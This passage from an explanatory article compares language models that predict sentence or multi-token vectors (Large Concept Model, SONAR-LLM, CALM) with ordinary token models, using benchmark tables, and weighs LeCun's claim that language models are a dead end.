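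The simplest version, with 1.6 billion weights, minimises the squared error, and its results directly demonstrate the averaging problem. On a set of short stories, its predictions were closer to the true next vector than those of any other version, with a distance of 0.177 against 0.233 for the best alternative. But when the researchers decoded the predictions into sentences and encoded those again, the lead disappeared (0.237 against 0.231). The predicted vector had been near the middle of several plausible sentences, and the decoder had to produce one sentence that might match none of them. After fine-tuning on stories, this version scored 0.48 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the alternative scored 0.94.

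The alternative uses diffusion, as image generators do. It starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the preceding sentences. Different noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can produce one continuation instead of an average of several. A small Llama trained on the same data still did slightly better on the stories, with a coherence of 0.98.

Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion weights on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences. They compared it with token models of similar size at summarising news articles, using three scores. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a summary written by a person, and the other two use classifiers to rate how fluent a summary is and whether it covers the main ideas.

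| | ROUGE-L, CNN DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSum | Fluency, XSum | Main ideas, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model, 7 billion weights | 36.5 | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.0 | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 36.1 | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 31.1 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The concept model had the best overlap but the worst classifier scores. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such classifiers favour text written by language models. That may be true for main ideas, where the human summaries scored only 0.42, but they scored 0.99 for fluency, so the concept model's low fluency is probably real. On documents of about 5,000 words, Llama also had much higher overlap than the concept model, with 37.7 against 26.9 for the shortest summaries.

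The clearest advantage was in languages other than English. The model trained only on English, but SONAR handles text in 200 languages, so the same transformer can summarise an article in Vietnamese or Burmese. The model averaged 20.2 across six languages that Llama officially supports, compared with Llama's 19.7, and did well in several languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Welsh. Meta acknowledged that there was still "a long path to reach the performance of current flagship LLMs", as InfoQ (2025) reported.

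### Sentence vectors with tokens as the target

*SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) kept the sentence vectors but changed the training target back to tokens. The model also predicts a SONAR vector for the next sentence. It then runs that vector through SONAR's frozen decoder and trains the predictor on the probability the decoder gives to each true token. It doesn't use diffusion, and it doesn't penalize a predicted vector for differing from the next sentence's actual vector if the decoder still produces the right words.

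They trained this model, both kinds of Large Concept Model, and an ordinary Llama on simple children's stories, using Meta's code for the concept models. GPT-4o then graded 512 continuations by each model on a scale of ten. The scores are for the largest size, with up to 900 million weights.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Sentence vectors, token target | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
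| Sentence vectors, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Sentence vectors, squared error | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The three sentence-level models use the same vectors, so the large gap between them comes from how they learn to predict those vectors. The one trained with a token target does best, but the ordinary token model beats all three. These models are small and the text is very simple, and Barrault and colleagues' diffusion model, trained on far more data, came much closer to a token model. Still, the ranking is the opposite of the one in VL-JEPA's comparison. Embeddings may be a better target for captions because a caption can be right in many wordings, while each sentence in a story has to fit the details of the last one.

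The sentence vectors also lose exact details. In a test of retrieving a number hidden in a long text, the model with the token target succeeded 21.6% of the time, and training the decoder as well raised that to 41%. Barrault and colleagues had found the same weakness in SONAR itself. When they added a little noise to a vector before decoding, the sentences that changed most included those with links, reference numbers and other figures.

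### Four tokens at a time

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used shorter units to avoid losing details. In its method, CALM, developed at Tencent, one vector stands for four tokens. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and rebuild it, turns each group of four tokens into 128 numbers and recovers over 99.9% of the tokens. Ten numbers were enough for that accuracy, but a small error in such a compact vector could make it decode to unrelated words. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder with noise and dropout so that nearby vectors decode to the same tokens.

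The language model then predicts the next vector instead of the next token, which cuts the number of steps by four. To avoid averaging, its final layers receive random noise along with the transformer's output, so each draw gives a different vector. The loss compares several draws with the true vector $z$ and with each other:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|\tilde z - z\| - \mathbb{E}\|\tilde z - \tilde z'\|,$$

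where $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z'$ are two independent draws from the model. Take tea as (1, 0) and coffee as (0, 1), equally likely. A model that always outputs the average, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 1.41, and so does one that always outputs tea. A model that outputs each half the time has a loss of 0.71. The first term is the same for all three, and the second rewards the model for spreading its draws as widely as the real outcomes are spread.

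Shao and colleagues trained CALM and ordinary transformers on about 230 billion tokens and tested them on Wikipedia text. Their BrierLM score measures how well a model predicts text, and higher is better. Operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| | Weights | Training operations (10²⁰) | Operations per token written (10⁸) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
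| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Transformer, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| Transformer, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

The medium CALM needs 44% fewer training operations than the small transformer and scores a little lower. The largest CALM comes close to the largest transformer with 13% fewer operations for training and 37% fewer for generating text, but it has twice as many weights. With one token per vector, CALM performs worse than a transformer and needs more computation, so the savings come from taking fewer steps, not from predicting vectors. With eight tokens per vector, quality drops further.

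CALM still decodes each predicted vector into four tokens and feeds those to the transformer to predict the next vector, because feeding the vectors back directly lowered the BrierLM score from 4.70 to 3.25 in a smaller model.

The operation counts don't translate directly into speed, and they depend on the unit being predicted. Barrault and colleagues calculate that their model needs less computation than a token model unless sentences are shorter than about ten tokens. For SONAR-LLM, Dragunov and colleagues put the break-even point at about 4,096 tokens of text, because encoding and decoding every sentence in a shorter text takes more computation than it saves.

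*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) has a language model predict discrete "concepts", each covering several tokens, as well as individual tokens. Extra concept layers raised the average score on a set of language tests by only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

### Losing the probabilities

A token model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and many of the standard tools for language models use those probabilities. A model that outputs a vector has no list of possible outputs to assign probabilities to, so each of these tools needs a substitute.

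Perplexity is calculated from a model's probabilities. Barrault and colleagues replaced it with a set of measures that included distance to the true vector. The averaging model did best on that measure but wrote the worst stories. BrierLM is a better substitute. It draws two continuations from the model, gives a point for each one that matches the real text, and subtracts a point if they match each other. If the next word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40%, a model that always outputs "tea" scores 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 on average. A model that draws each word at its true rate scores 2 × 0.52 − 0.52 = 0.52, so the score rewards matching the true probabilities. On ordinary transformers, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with the standard loss.

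Users often make a language model's text more predictable by lowering its temperature, which means raising each probability to a power and rescaling the results. Shao and colleagues' model doesn't compute these probabilities, so they get the same effect by drawing repeatedly. For a temperature of one half, they draw two samples and keep them only if they are identical. If the model produces "tea" 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%, two draws agree on "tea" 81% of the time and on "coffee" 1%, so "tea" comes out about 99% of the time. But groups of four tokens rarely match, so the method draws a large batch and favours the groups that repeat. Matching an ordinary temperature of 0.5 took about 200 draws per step. Each draw uses only the small final layers and the decoder, but the extra computation still reduces the savings.

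The usual reinforcement learning methods are harder to replace because they reward a good answer by raising its log-probability, which CALM can't compute. Distillation has the same problem because it trains a small model to match a large one's probabilities. Shao and colleagues leave both as open questions. SONAR-LLM avoids the problem because its decoder still assigns a probability to each token. This is a practical reason to keep tokens as the training target even when the model predicts vectors.

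All these models also depend on a separately trained decoder to turn their vectors into readable text. This hardly matters for CALM, which decodes at every step, but VL-JEPA can run for seconds or minutes without producing any text. The decoded text also depends on the decoder as well as the vector, and SONAR is so sensitive to noise that two nearly identical vectors can produce sentences with different meanings.

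### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, AMI, raised a reported one billion dollars to build world models. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said that large language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). "Dead end" is the article's phrase for his view. He argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

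The claim about the child concerns data and doesn't address the training target, which is what the case for JEPAs is about. Someone could accept that models need video and still train them to predict pixels or tokens, as many groups do. The size of the data is also a weak guide to what a network can learn from it. Most of a video repeats what came a moment before, and V-JEPA 2 gained only one point from eleven times as much video. Text leaves out most of what a child sees, but people have already selected what is worth writing down, and text keeps some information about the visual world. In Balestriero and LeCun's own experiment, text encoders that had never processed an image still grouped captions in partly the same way as an image encoder grouped the photographs.

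VL-JEPA's results give some support to LeCun's position on understanding physical events. In one test, a model sees pictures from before and after a change and must choose which of four video clips shows the action that caused it. VL-JEPA scored 65.7%, against 57.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, a token model with 72 billion weights. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2 scored between 52% and 56%, but they worked from written captions of the pictures and clips. All these models were old by the end of 2026, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

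The evidence favours token models on reasoning, tool use and agentic tasks. The VL-JEPA paper, which LeCun co-wrote, says that token models excel at these tasks and that VL-JEPA isn't meant as a universal alternative to them.

How much this counts against LeCun depends on what he means by real intelligence. He accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well, so their success at reasoning or tool use doesn't refute him, and it doesn't show that they could do a physical task such as loading a dishwasher. That success is also weak evidence for next-token prediction itself. The leading companies don't publish their models' full training objectives, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability came from predicting tokens and how much from later training.
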